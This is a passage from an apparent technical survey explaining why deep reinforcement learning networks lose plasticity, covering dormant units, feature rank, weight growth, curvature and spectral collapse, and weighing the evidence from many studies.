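Here $H$ is the number of units in the layer, and a unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. Suppose a layer has four units with average activations of 2.0, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The layer's average is 1.0, so the scores equal the activations. With a threshold of 0.1, only the last unit is dormant. Because the score is relative to the layer's average, the same unit would be the only dormant one if all four activations fell to a hundredth of their size.

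In DQN agents playing Atari games, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier. The number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time the researchers reshuffled them. They then trained agents on a fixed dataset of Atari play, so that the inputs could not shift. Dormant units still accumulated with the usual moving targets, but declined when the targets were random and fixed. In these experiments, changing targets contributed more to dormancy than changing inputs did.

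Researchers disagree about the role of targets. Klein and colleagues report a counterargument that new targets should in theory require changes only to the output layer, whereas new inputs may force a network to relearn its features.

Once a unit became dormant, it usually stayed that way, and removing dormant units during training did not affect the agent's performance. Dormant units therefore reduce a network's usable capacity. To test how this affects new learning, Sokar and colleagues took a DQN network with many dormant units and trained it to match the outputs of a better agent. A freshly initialised network kept improving, while the old one got worse and gained more dormant units. This is a direct sign of lost plasticity, but dormancy may not explain the whole gap, because the old network's remaining weights also differed from fresh ones.

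### Saturated and linearised units

A unit can have a high activation and still learn almost nothing. The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and its slope is $1 - \tanh^2(z)$. At $z = 5$ the output is 0.9999 and the slope is about 0.0002, so hardly any gradient passes through. A unit that stays in such a flat region is saturated. Klein and colleagues describe an agent that controls simulated robots from images. Its policy often saturated in this way, choosing actions at the limits of their range, and the failing runs did not recover.

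A ReLU can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming linear. This happens when $z$ is positive for every input, so the unit always outputs $z$ unchanged. Gradients still flow through it, but it no longer contributes the nonlinearity a network needs to represent more than linear functions.

| Unit | Pre-activation | Output | Gradient for incoming weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ReLU | Always negative | Zero | None |
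| Linearised ReLU | Always positive | Equal to the pre-activation | Passes in full |
| Saturated tanh | Always far from zero | Close to 1 or −1 | Almost none |

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* that when every unit has become linear, the output gradients are linear functions of the input, so the rank of the neural tangent kernel can't exceed the number of input dimensions. For example, if each state consists of 10 numbers, the kernel for 1,000 states has a rank of at most 10. To a first approximation, one update can change the 1,000 outputs only in combinations of 10 patterns. Dead units can lower that limit further.

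### Measuring gradients instead of activations

The dormancy score can mislead when the units aren't ReLUs. For example, a layer might have two tanh units with constant pre-activations of 0.02 and 5. Their outputs are 0.02 and 0.9999, so their dormancy scores are about 0.04 and 1.96. The score marks the first unit as dormant, although its slope is almost 1 and it can learn easily. The second unit appears healthy but is saturated.

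Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed replacing the activation in the formula with the size of the loss gradient at each unit:

$$G_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|\nabla_{h_i}L(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|\nabla_{h_k}L(x)|}$$

They give two further reasons for the change, both concerning newer network designs. Some networks have several branches and add their outputs together before the activation function, so the measured activation doesn't reflect what the units in any one branch contribute. Many networks also normalise their layers, which rescales each unit's output according to the outputs of the others.

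The researchers tested this with a branched, normalised network that controlled a simulated dog. The activation score missed many units with very weak gradients and selected others with strong ones. Removing units with low gradient scores also did less damage than removing those with low activation scores. The two measures worked about equally well in a plain ReLU network, as expected, because a ReLU that always outputs zero passes no gradient to its incoming weights.

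These comparisons averaged only three or four runs per method, but the argument from the activation functions doesn't depend on them. Like the dormancy score, the gradient score compares a unit with the rest of its layer, so neither would detect a layer in which every unit had weakened by the same proportion.

### Features that no longer distinguish states

Even if all the units are active, they may respond to states in much the same way. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the network's features, $\phi(s)$, and the value estimate is a weighted sum of them. Let $\Phi$ be a matrix whose rows are the features of a sample of states. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how far the feature vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that covers 99% of their sum:

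$$\mathrm{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}$$

Suppose the singular values are 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5, which sum to 100. The first two make up 98% of the sum and the first three make up 99.5%, so the effective rank at a 99% threshold is 3. If the largest value grew from 90 to 990 and the others stayed the same, it would make up 99% of the sum by itself. The effective rank would then fall to 1, even though the three smaller directions would still exist.

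When the effective rank of a network's features is low, the network gives many states similar features, and the final layer has trouble assigning them different values. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found that rank declined in agents trained on fixed datasets of Atari play. Their networks had 512 features, but the effective rank often fell to between 20 and 100, and performance usually fell with it. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the decline. In agents that collected their own data, more updates per environment step made the rank fall sooner.

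The proposed cause is bootstrapping. Kumar and colleagues showed that, in simplified networks, gradient descent strengthens the largest singular values much faster than the small ones. Suppose one round of training reproduces 99% of a strong pattern in the targets but only 50% of a weak one. With fixed targets, further training can recover the rest. But if the network's outputs become the next targets, the missing half of the weak pattern is lost. After five such rounds, 95% of the strong pattern remains but only 3% of the weak one.

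Real agents also receive rewards, which restore some of the missing detail, so the rank can rise from one round to the next. But as the value estimates approach the correct ones, the targets come to resemble the network's own outputs, and training becomes more like copying. The analysis predicts that rank will then fall, although it assumes a fixed policy and fixed data.

The experiments support the view that bootstrapping causes the effective rank to collapse. The rank collapsed when the researchers trained networks with bootstrapping, even if they started each round with a freshly initialised network, but not when they trained on the full returns that followed each state. Low rank is therefore distinct from loss of plasticity, since a new network can also develop it if its targets come from earlier estimates. But low rank can make later targets harder to fit. In a small grid world, where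 the researchers could calculate the correct values, the features became steadily worse at representing those values as the rank fell.

A modest fall in rank does not reliably predict poor performance. Klein and colleagues describe a large study of agents trained on fixed data in which the relationship between rank and performance depended on the learning rate and activation function. Only a collapse to very low rank consistently identified agents that had failed to fit their targets.

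These results need not conflict with the finding that temporal-difference learning favours networks that generalise little, because generalisation between states depends on the gradients of all the weights, whereas effective rank concerns only the features in the last hidden layer. Effective rank also fell most clearly when agents made many updates on limited data.

### Testing the capacity to fit new targets

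A more direct test is to give the network new targets and see how well it fits them. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, defined target-fitting capacity as

$$C = \mathbb{E}_f\,\mathbb{E}_x\left(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x)\right)^2$$

where $f$ is a randomly chosen target function and $g_{\theta'}$ is the network after a fixed amount of training on it. Despite the name, this is an error, so a higher number means less capacity.

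*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports training networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with targets generated by a randomly initialised network, and replacing the targets 30 times. Small networks fitted each new set of targets less well than the one before, and the decline was greatest in those with ReLUs. Networks with about a million weights fitted later sets better than earlier ones. This makes it hard to predict what will happen in an Atari agent, because nobody knows in advance whether its network is large or small relative to the difficulty of the game.

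Lyle and colleagues saved copies of DQN, Rainbow and another value-based agent at different stages of training. They then trained each copy for 50,000 steps to fit random targets for states from its replay buffer. In most games, copies from later in training fitted the targets somewhat less well on average, so the agents had lost some capacity while playing a single game.

The researchers also measured what they called the feature rank, the number of singular values of the features that exceed a fixed threshold. Unlike effective rank, this count falls when all the features shrink towards zero. If singular values of 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5 all fell to a thousandth of their size, the effective rank would still be 3, but with a threshold of 0.01 the feature rank would fall from 4 to 1.

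This collapse occurred mainly in games with few rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. When nearly every target is zero, a network can reduce its error by shrinking its features, which leaves it with little to use when a reward appears. In one run on a version of Pong with rare rewards, the agent began to make progress only after its features recovered.

The two tests sometimes gave different results. In games with frequent rewards, the networks got worse at fitting new targets even though their feature rank did not consistently decline. Some agents with a high feature rank also performed poorly. A low rank can therefore be a warning sign, but a high rank doesn't guarantee that the network can still learn.

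### Sudden changes and large targets

*Disentangling* (Lyle and colleagues) examined how changes in the targets damage a network. In one experiment, a small network memorised random labels for images of digits, and the researchers then reshuffled the labels. The network still gave high probability to the old labels, which were now wrong for most images, so its errors and gradients were large.

Training first reduced the network's confidence in its old answers, mostly by shrinking the features rather than the output layer's weights. Shrinking a ReLU feature means lowering its pre-activation, and in many units the updates did this for every image. When the steps were large, all of a unit's pre-activations became negative within a few updates, and the unit died. The updates raised the pre-activations of other units, which became linear. Later, as the network learned the new labels, its gradients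 became more varied and some units recovered.

The Adam optimiser makes these steps larger. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With a steady gradient, each step is about as large as the learning rate. If a change of task suddenly makes a weight's gradient a thousand times larger, then with the usual settings the steps grow to more than six times the learning rate within about a dozen updates, because the average of the squares adapts more slowly than the average of the gradients. When the researchers cleared both averages at the change of task, about half as many units died.

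Smaller changes did much less harm. In tests on photographs, the researchers replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time. They replaced smaller fractions more often so that the total was the same. Replacing 1% at a time had little effect, while 10% already caused a rapid decline. Liu and Mou also found a benefit from gradual change.

Large targets can reduce plasticity even if they never change. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on random targets, adding a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32 to all of them, and then gave each network new targets. Networks first trained with a larger constant fitted the new targets worse. Targets with a wide range but an average of zero did not have this effect, so the problem came from the large average.

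The networks represented that average by creating a feature direction that was nearly the same for every input, although they could have used the output layer's bias, a single number added to every prediction. In networks without normalisation, a constant of 100 raised the largest singular value from around a thousand to around a hundred million. One direction then dominated the features, as in the example with 990, and the differences between inputs became tiny by comparison.

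Value-based agents often have to learn targets whose average is large compared with the differences between them. In one experiment, a DQN agent saw an image and received a reward of 1 for choosing the right label. The next image was random, so the choice affected only the immediate reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the right action was worth 100 and every wrong action was worth 99, so the agent had to learn a difference of 1 from targets that averaged over 99. The agent lost plasticity on this task, even though the rules never changed.

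### Large weights and the effective step size

Large errors also affect the weights. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so when the network predicts 0, the gradient is 100 times as large for a target of 100 as for a target of 1. Klein and colleagues suggest that repeated large gradients cause the weights to grow. Larger weights can push units into saturation and, in networks without normalisation, can also make the outputs too sensitive to each update.

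In networks with normalisation, larger weights have the opposite effect. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's pre-activations to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so multiplying all the weights that feed into it by 10 doesn't change its output. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, and turning a long vector requires a larger step than turning a short one by the same angle.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, express this as an effective learning rate. If $\eta$ is the nominal learning rate and $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the weight vector, then

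$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2} \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|} \text{ if each step has a fixed length}$$

Under gradient descent, the effective learning rate falls with the square of the weights' length, because longer weights also produce smaller gradients. If the weights become 10 times as long, the effective learning rate falls to a hundredth of its original value under gradient descent and to a tenth with steps of fixed length. Adam behaves more like the fixed-length case.

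The researchers trained two otherwise identical networks, one with layer normalisation and one without, on photographs whose random labels they replaced 500 times. In both, the weights grew and performance declined. The output gradients became large and unstable in the network without normalisation, but shrank in the normalised one. When the researchers restored the normalised network's weights to their original length after each task, without changing their direction, it kept learning as well as a new network. Because the rescaling didn't alter anything the network had learned, this is strong evidence that small effective steps caused its decline.

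Weights can become harder to change even without normalisation. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes a suggestion that Adam is slow to change large weights because it limits the size of each step. With steps of 0.001, halving a weight of 0.1 takes 50 updates, while halving a weight of 10 takes 5,000. A unit's incoming and outgoing weights also change very slowly if both are close to zero, because the gradient for each depends on the other.

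It isn't clear how much weight growth matters in ordinary Atari agents. In Seaquest, the *Disentangling* study found that the weights grew only modestly, to a level several orders of magnitude below the one that caused trouble in the image experiments. A smaller effective step can also be useful. In the normalisation study, Lyle and colleagues found that value-based agents needed small steps to learn some parts of the value function. Smaller steps become harmful when they come too soon, while the agent still has a lot to learn.

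### Vanishing, exploding and collinear gradients

Training computes gradients for the early layers by working backwards from the output and multiplying by the effect of each layer in turn. If each of ten layers halves the gradient, less than a thousandth of it reaches the first layer, while if each increases it by half, it becomes about 58 times as large. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients. Vanishing gradients leave a network unable to correct its errors, as happened to Rainbow in the late visits to Alien.

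Exploding gradients usually do more damage because they make training unstable. Klein and colleagues list several situations that produce them, including deep networks without regularisation and robots with many joints, such as a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions. Exploding gradients also accompany runaway value estimates like those Hussing and colleagues observed, because large errors produce large gradients, which increase the weights and then the estimates.

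Gradients of normal size can still be of little use if they all point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the output gradients for two states are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). To raise the first state's value by 1 and lower the second's by 1, the weights must change by (1, −20). If the gradients were perpendicular, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), a change of (1, −1) would be enough.

The neural tangent kernel for the two collinear gradients is

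$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues, which determine how fast gradient descent corrects different patterns of error, are about 2.005 and 0.005. The network therefore corrects an error that the two states share about 400 times as fast as a difference between their errors. With the perpendicular gradients, it would correct both at the same speed.

In the *Disentangling* study, Lyle and colleagues calculated this kernel on batches of 64 inputs for four networks. One was new, one had been trained on large targets, and two had memorised many sets of random labels. Of the last two, one used ReLUs and the other used leaky ReLUs, which let some gradient through when $z$ is negative. The three trained networks differed in their training or activation function, but their kernels had a similar defect. The off-diagonal entries were close to a low-rank matrix, so an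 update for one input tended to change the outputs for many others in the same few patterns.

### Sharpness and the loss of curvature

The gradient describes how the loss changes over a small step in the weights, but the gradient itself changes as the weights move. This change is called curvature, and it is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The Hessian's eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

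Sharpness limits the step size. If the loss in some direction is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1 - \alpha\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With a curvature $\lambda$ of 100, training diverges if $\alpha$ is above 0.02. A safe rate of 0.01 removes the error in that direction in one step, but in a direction with a curvature of 1 it shrinks the error by only 1% per step. In the *Disentangling* study, networks with larger weights tended to have sharper losses. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) also favoured an explanation based on the shape of the loss, because it found no reliable causal link between plasticity loss and feature rank, saturated units or weight size.

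Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, measured how many directions have useful curvature. They applied the 99% rule to the Hessian at the start of each new task:

$$\mathrm{erank}(H) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i(H)}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i(H)} > 0.99\right\}$$

Sharpness can rise while the effective rank falls. If the singular values are 10, 9, 8 and 7, the effective rank is 4. If they are 1,000, 1, 1 and 1, the sharpness is 100 times as high but the effective rank is 1.

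At the start of a new task, a network has large errors to correct, and if the loss is flat in most directions, training can make progress in only a few. In four series of image tasks, Lewandowski and colleagues found that the effective rank of the Hessian fell when networks lost plasticity and stayed fairly constant when they didn't. Flatness isn't always a bad sign, as solutions in flat regions often generalise better in supervised learning.

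A full Hessian is too large to compute for most networks, so they approximated it using the loss gradients $g_i$ of individual examples:

$$\hat{H} = \sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}$$

The nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix are the same as those of the matrix of inner products $g_i^{\top}g_j$, so its effective rank measures how many different directions the examples' gradients pointed in. The gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) would give an effective rank of 1, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give 2. A loss of curvature measured this way is therefore closely related to collinear gradients and isn't entirely separate evidence of damage.

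The approximation was accurate during the first few tasks on a small problem where the researchers could check it, and somewhat less accurate after plasticity had declined. They did not find out what makes networks lose curvature. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) gives an example of this loss of curvature in a network that learned a long series of image tasks. The network's Hessian had a broad range of positive eigenvalues at task 50, but only a few that stood out from zero by task 300.

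Most of this evidence comes from supervised learning, where researchers can keep every task equally difficult. Researchers have begun to examine the same quantities in reinforcement learning. *SingularClip* (2026) cites a study that linked the performance of reinforcement learning agents to how evenly curvature is spread across directions. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) presents a theory in which agents lose plasticity through both falling rank and weakening gradients.

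## Which of these changes cause the loss

Dormant units, low rank, large weights and uneven curvature often appear together in networks that have stopped learning, so each can correlate with poor learning without causing it. Dormant units, for example, might prevent learning. But large errors after a change of targets might also make units dormant and separately move the weights to values from which training is slow, in which case reviving the units would help little.

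Dormant units can also accompany faster learning. *Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2026) compares two PPO agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, one with ReLUs and one with no activation functions. The ReLU agent had more dormant units but learned faster, which He counts as evidence against the idea that dormancy causes loss of plasticity. But a network without activation functions can represent only linear functions of its input, and that alone could explain why it learned more slowly.

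To show that a property causes the loss, researchers have to change that property, leave the rest of the network alone, and compare how well it learns with how well a fresh network learns on the same data. In the cleanest example so far, Lyle and colleagues restored a normalised network's ability to learn just by shrinking its weights. Resetting a dormant unit is a less precise test because it replaces the unit's weights as well as making it active.

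*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) notes that an agent may also fail because it explores poorly, which can make such a comparison hard to interpret. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) avoided this problem by using thousands of supervised tasks built from ImageNet photographs. However, a cause found in supervised learning may matter less for an agent playing a game.

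### Four explanations that failed the same test

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* tested whether the loss is caused by large weights, low-rank weight matrices, low-rank features or inactive units. The researchers trained 128 DQN agents on small problems made from image classification, in which the agent saw an image from one of ten classes and chose one of ten actions. In one version, it earned a reward for naming the true class, and in another the labels were random. In a third, it earned a reward only for the last class and had to answer correctly to move from each class to the next.

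Every 5,000 steps, the researchers copied the network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps on random targets, using ten different target functions. They centred the targets on the network's current average output because fresh networks, whose outputs average close to zero, would otherwise have started with an advantage.

The researchers reasoned that a cause should correlate with plasticity in the same direction in every problem, but none of the four changes did. Larger weights correlated with more loss of plasticity when the images were photographs, but with slightly less when they were handwritten digits. The correlation for the rank of the weight matrices also reversed between photographs and digits. For feature rank and inactive units, it reversed when the rewards changed. All the correlations were weak, and in many of the problems there was none.

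This rules out each property as a complete explanation. The paper also rules out a property as a cause at all if its correlation reverses, which is too strong, because a second property can reverse the correlation. Suppose that 10% more dead units always raises a network's error by 1, but in one task the agents with 10% more dead units also have smaller weights, which lower the error by 3. In that task, more dead units go with an error that is 2 lower, even though the dead units themselves still raise it.

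The way the copies failed prompted the investigation of curvature. Copies from later in training improved more slowly and more erratically. Sometimes the error rose even on the batch that had produced the update, a sign that the step was too large for the curvature. A network caught in a bad local minimum would have improved for a while and then leveled off at a high error.

Another experiment used two networks with identical starting weights. One was trained on changing targets, while the other's weights were moved in random directions by steps of the same length. Sharpness rose in both, but the largest curvatures grew much faster in the trained network. Its gradients also began to conflict, unlike the other network's, so that improving the output for some inputs made it worse for others. Drifting away from well-chosen starting weights therefore doesn't fully explain the damage, and the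 direction in which training moves the weights also matters.

None of these experiments changed only curvature. Layer normalisation, which is supposed to smooth the loss landscape, preserved plasticity well and raised Atari scores, but it also changes much else in a network. The paper acknowledges that the higher scores can't be definitively attributed to better plasticity.

### Why rank predicts performance only sometimes

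Kumar and colleagues found that effective rank and performance usually fell together in agents trained on fixed datasets. *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested this over a wider range of settings. With one algorithm and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank did score better on Atari games. When the researchers added more models and settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed rank matched the best scores from the narrower comparison.

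The gap in score between high-rank and low-rank agents depended heavily on the activation function. In the game Gravitar, agents above the median rank scored 1.15 normalised units higher than those below it among ReLU networks, but only 0.19 higher among tanh networks. In Asterix, the gap was 0.09 for ReLU networks and close to zero for tanh networks.

Gulcehre and colleagues note that splitting agents by rank is not a true intervention, since nobody can set the rank directly. They could only change other settings and see how the rank responded:

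| Change | Effect on final rank |
|---|---|
| ReLU replaced by tanh | +67 ± 7 |
| Learning rate cut from 0.0003 to 0.00003 | −54 ± 8 |
| Target network refreshed every 200 steps instead of 2,500 | −15 ± 8 |
| Sharpness-aware training added | −10 ± 8 |

Raising the rank in this way did not reliably raise the score. A low rank is also harmless at the start of training, when the rank can fall to a single digit within a few updates while the agent learns simple behaviour. It rises again as the behaviour becomes more complex. In some runs it later collapses again, often to 1, and the score usually falls with it. A low rank may therefore mean that an agent with a small learning rate has barely begun to learn, or that one with a large learning rate has already reached the later collapse.

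Many ReLUs were dead by the late collapse. Recurrent networks with tanh units avoided the collapse on a different set of tasks, but collapsed when the researchers substituted ReLUs. This suggests that rank partly reflected damage to ReLU units. It also complicates the bootstrapping explanation, because the tanh agents bootstrapped too. However, the study measured scores, and an agent trained on a fixed dataset can score badly without having lost the ability to fit new targets.

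### Spectral collapse as a common explanation

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (ICML 2026) argues that inactive units, low-rank features and large weights are aspects of one problem. In its account, the Hessian has lost its curvature in most directions by the time a new task starts, and gradient descent can no longer make useful progress.

The paper derives this for a simplified ReLU network in which each unit's pattern of switching on and off is frozen. The outputs are then linear in the weights that train. With squared error, gradient descent shrinks the error separately along each eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the eigenvalue, the fraction left after $K$ steps is

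$$(1-\eta\lambda)^K$$

After 500 steps, less than 1% of the error remains along an eigenvector with $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, but about 95% remains along one with $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$. Whether the network can learn a new task in a fixed number of steps therefore depends on how much of the task's error lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The paper also proves that the kernel, weighted by the loss, has the same spectrum as a standard approximation to the Hessian, so when the kernel has few large eigenvalues, the loss also has few directions of high curvature.

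This would explain why remedies aimed at different symptoms all seem to help. In the paper's experiments, existing methods for preserving plasticity prevented spectral collapse, even though their designers were trying to solve other problems.

But any network that is learning well could have a healthy spectrum. The paper's remedy combines a penalty on large weights with a term that keeps feature rank high, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. And because the theory makes slow learning almost equivalent to missing curvature, it describes how the network fails more than it explains what damaged it.

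Sharpness alone is a weaker explanation. When Grieco and colleagues lowered PPO's learning rate to match the rising sharpness, the simulated ant no longer collapsed but still adapted poorly to new floors. This is compatible with spectral collapse, since a learning rate small enough for the sharpest direction slows progress in the flat ones even further. Gulcehre and colleagues found that sharpness-aware training, which favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss, slightly lowered feature rank, so flattening the loss evidently doesn't repair all the other changes.

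### A high rank with no learning at all

*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network can have nearly full rank and still be unable to learn a particular task. In one construction, a two-layer ReLU network has output weights of zero and gives two of its 100 inputs identical features. The new task requires an output of +1 for one of these two inputs, −1 for the other and 0 for the remaining 98.

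The corrections for the first and second inputs cancel exactly, so the output weights don't change. The hidden weights don't change either, because their gradients pass through output weights that are zero. Gradient descent therefore makes no progress at any learning rate, even though the features and the kernel both have a rank of 98 out of a possible 100. A wide enough network with random hidden weights can, with high probability, remove almost all of the error in one step.

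Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, but it is still a problem for any measure that counts directions regardless of the targets. The example is consistent with the spectral collapse theory, whose predictions depend on where the task's error lies, because all of the error here lies in directions that the kernel cannot change.

Their alternative, called optimisation readiness, multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its reliability from batch to batch. A standard bound shows why both matter. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $\hat{g}$ the noisy gradient from a batch, and $\beta$ the largest curvature. With the best learning rate, one step lowers the loss on average by at least

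$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{2\beta}\cdot\frac{\|g\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{g}\|^2}$$

The second factor is 1 if all batches give the same gradient, and 0.1 if the noise's average squared size is nine times the true gradient's.

On two standard series of supervised tasks, optimisation readiness was more reliable than earlier measures at ranking saved networks by how much they would improve. On one series it worked well even with 0.1% of the validation data. But it needs data from the new task, and researchers can't use it to find out why a gradient has become weak or noisy. They may also need to use it carefully with PPO, where gradients can grow because the policy has stopped exploring. It is a promising way to detect the loss, but it doesn't show what causes it.

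### Are old solutions traps?

According to He, weights that were optimal for an old task can become a poor local optimum for a new one. Some weights get stuck there, and the rest have to compensate. The network may learn to silence units that now interfere, in which case units would go dormant because weights are stuck. Penalties on large weights would help by keeping the network from settling too deeply into any one solution.

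To test this, He took the value networks of the HalfCheetah agents after 20 million steps and trained them on an unrelated regression problem with the same number of inputs. The networks, including the one with many dormant units, learned it about as well as a fresh network. He concludes that loss of plasticity is specific to tasks that resemble the old one.

The experiment is a useful counterexample to the idea that dormant units always prevent learning. It is much weaker evidence for traps, because both agents had learned to run and the experiment doesn't first show that the networks had lost plasticity on any task.

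Other results fit the hypothesis poorly. He expects a large task change to free trapped weights by making the old optimum irrelevant, but abrupt changes did the most damage in Liu and Mou's supervised experiments. A trapped network should also level off at a high error, but the networks in *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* mainly learned more slowly. These experiments used different networks and tasks, so traps may still matter in other settings.

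Under certain assumptions, He also proves that a unit with zero output has zero gradient, and that the reverse holds if its output is zero for at least one input. This equivalence can't show whether the zero output or the zero gradient came first. Experiments that perturb trapped weights or train without gradients would be better tests. The paper, which He labels incomplete, announces such experiments but doesn't report them.

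### What the policy's standard deviation can explain

The collapse of PPO's standard deviation $\sigma$ is unusually well supported as a cause of the loss, because researchers can change $\sigma$ directly. On the ant task, giving PPO the values of $\sigma$ from a successful run was enough to prevent the decline.

Grieco and colleagues also tested whether $\sigma$ alters the shape of the loss. They trained a simulated robot arm and reset $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 iterations. Each reset changed $\sigma$ suddenly while the network's weights stayed almost the same, which makes it easier to separate the effects of $\sigma$ from those of the weights. Between resets, the gradients and the sharpness grew at close to the rates the theory predicts.

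As the policy's standard deviation $\sigma$ approaches zero, the effective rank of the Hessian on a batch provably can't exceed the number of action dimensions times the number of samples. For the ant's eight action dimensions and a batch of 64, the limit is 512, however many weights the network has. Large gradients, high sharpness and a low-rank Hessian can therefore all appear in PPO because the policy has become too narrow. Attributing spectral collapse in such an agent to the weights requires checking $\sigma$ first.

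The same problem affects comparisons between remedies. When Grieco and colleagues tested the final policies without random actions, a method that regularly resets little-used units scored 20% lower than a weight penalty alone. The resetting method had ranked higher in earlier work, which left the random actions in.

However, DQN has no $\sigma$, and neither do image classifiers. Both can lose plasticity, so a narrowing policy can't be the general cause.

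### Changing inputs and changing targets

An agent's inputs and targets usually change together, but Sokar and colleagues' experiments on a fixed dataset suggested that moving targets are a cause of dormant units. In two of the three image problems in *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, the agent's actions did not affect which images came next, so the input distribution stayed the same. The agents could still lose plasticity, so changing targets can be enough to cause the loss.

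According to Klein and colleagues, Elsayed and Mahmood hold the opposing view, that new targets require changes only to the output layer. Elsayed and Mahmood link changing targets more closely to forgetting. Changing only the output layer works when, for example, two classes swap names. But an output layer with 512 features can match arbitrary values for only about 512 states, and a replay buffer may hold a million. Gradient descent also changes the earlier layers, whether or not the new targets require it.

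Changing only the inputs can also cause a loss of plasticity. In the bit-flipping problem that Dohare and colleagues used, networks lost plasticity even though the function stayed the same. Shuffling the pixels of digit images has a similar effect. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proves that such shuffling leaves the kernel unchanged in its simplified setting, and attributes the decline to a gradual loss of fast directions.

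The loss doesn't require bootstrapping either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. The paper then trained a network to predict the value of each policy in turn, using returns from actual play as targets. The network lost plasticity even though it did not explore and its targets did not include its own estimates. Both the inputs and the targets changed, so this experiment can't show which mattered more.

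*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* separates the two in a formula. Suppose the replay buffer keeps everything, and the network has fully fitted the data from the first $k-1$ episodes. When episode $k$ arrives, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_k = \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla L_{\text{new}} + \text{the effect of changed targets}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new episode. After 1,000 episodes, the newest one has a weight of only a thousandth. If the targets don't move, the starting gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, and the paper argues that training may then linger near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat.

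This special case applies to the last step of an episode, which has no later value to bootstrap from. At earlier steps, the targets can keep moving. The new episode would also be a thousandth of the data for a newly initialized network trained on the same buffer, so the dilution can slow an agent's adaptation without any loss of plasticity. The paper's remedy, sampling recent experience more often, improved several kinds of agent, but it would do that whether they had lost plasticity or only needed more recent data.

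### One cause or several

Klein and colleagues separate the conditions that start the loss of plasticity, such as changing data, from the faults that develop inside the network. They suggest that in value-based agents, large, moving targets may produce large gradients, which make the weights grow and the loss landscape sharper. Each of these steps would then correlate with poor learning, and preventing any of them could help. They think a high replay ratio amplifies the problem but doesn't start it, because ordinary DQN agents lose plasticity in games such as Phoenix without a high replay ratio.

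A single causal chain doesn't explain all the evidence, though. Rescaling the weights was enough for the normalised network, while controlling $\sigma$ was enough on the ant task. In other experiments, sudden large steps from the Adam optimiser killed units. Combining a weight penalty with another kind of remedy also tends to work better than either alone. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* interprets this as a sign of several mechanisms, but the evidence is weaker because two partial remedies for the same fault could also work better together.

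The evidence therefore favours several causes that can act separately. Many of them may impair learning in the same way, by leaving gradient descent with too few directions in which it can make quick progress. This is the most plausible role for spectral collapse. How much each cause contributes in an ordinary Atari agent is still unknown.

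## How interference can wear down the ability to learn

Each update changes a network's outputs for states outside the training batch. Some researchers think these changes, repeated over millions of updates, make the network worse at learning. If they are right, interference causes loss of plasticity as well as forgetting.

Many agents have one network for values and another for the policy, so they have two kinds of churn. Suppose an update changes the value network's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and the policy network's from $\phi$ to $\phi'$. For a state $\bar s$ and action $\bar a$ outside the batch, the value churn and the policy churn are

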